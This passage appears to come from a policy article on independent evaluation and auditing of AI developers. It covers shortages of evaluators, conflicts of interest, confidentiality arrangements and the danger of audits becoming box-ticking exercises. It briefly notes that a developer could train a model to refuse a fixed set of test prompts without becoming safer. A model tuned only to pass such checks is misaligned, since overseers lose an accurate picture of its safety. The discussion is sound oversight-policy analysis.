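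Strict rules on independence would further reduce the supply of qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. A long cooling-off period would exclude many people who learned a developer's training methods by working on them. Evaluators could instead keep a developer's recent employees off its cases but let them examine its competitors.

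AI tools have not removed the shortage. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

More money should ease the shortage over time. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of AI models for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Brundage and colleagues think the field could soon provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, though not the highest. They also suggest that organisations combine their expertise through subcontracting. The shortage is a good reason to introduce strict rules gradually, starting with the largest developers, but not to let developers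 choose their evaluators, since assigning evaluators takes no more of them than letting developers choose.

### Secrets and exclusive contracts

Wider access means more people could leak a model's secrets or take them to a competitor. According to Reuters, developers have discussed two precautions with evaluators. One is to have the company's employees watch embedded teams as they work. The other is to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

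Having a colleague from the security department in the room when an evaluator talks to an engineer could make the evaluation less independent, because the engineer is less likely to describe a problem candidly. An exclusive contract could also make it less independent by increasing the developer's leverage. An evaluator that divides its work equally among four developers would lose a quarter of its business if one left, but an evaluator confined to one developer could lose everything. Exclusive contracts would also use up scarce staff, because six developers would need six separate organisations.

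A narrower restriction would apply to people instead of organisations. An evaluator could keep separate teams for rival developers and show the most sensitive material to only a few members, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Financial auditors and computer security testing firms already handle clients' secrets under such conditions. Leaks would still be possible, but the risk would depend on how many people see the most sensitive files, and that number can remain small even when the evaluator has wide access to everything else.

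### When a standard becomes a form

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Requiring more audits may make this more likely, because auditors can meet a sudden rise in demand by doing each audit less thoroughly. Developers can also prepare for a fixed test. If a standard required every model to refuse the same 500 dangerous requests, a developer could train its model to refuse those 500 without making it safer in general.

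Current evaluation methods are weak, which adds to the problem. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A law that required today's tests could force evaluators to keep using them after better ones appeared.

This objection applies much more to rules about methods than to rules about working conditions. A standard can require 20 days, a list of conflicts of interest and the right to publish, and still let the evaluator decide what to look for. AEF-1 mostly sets rules of this kind. Brundage and colleagues would likewise let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit when something unexpected comes up, and keep some of the criteria secret from the company. An evaluator could still meet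 every condition and do poor work, and someone would have to repeat part of the work to find out.
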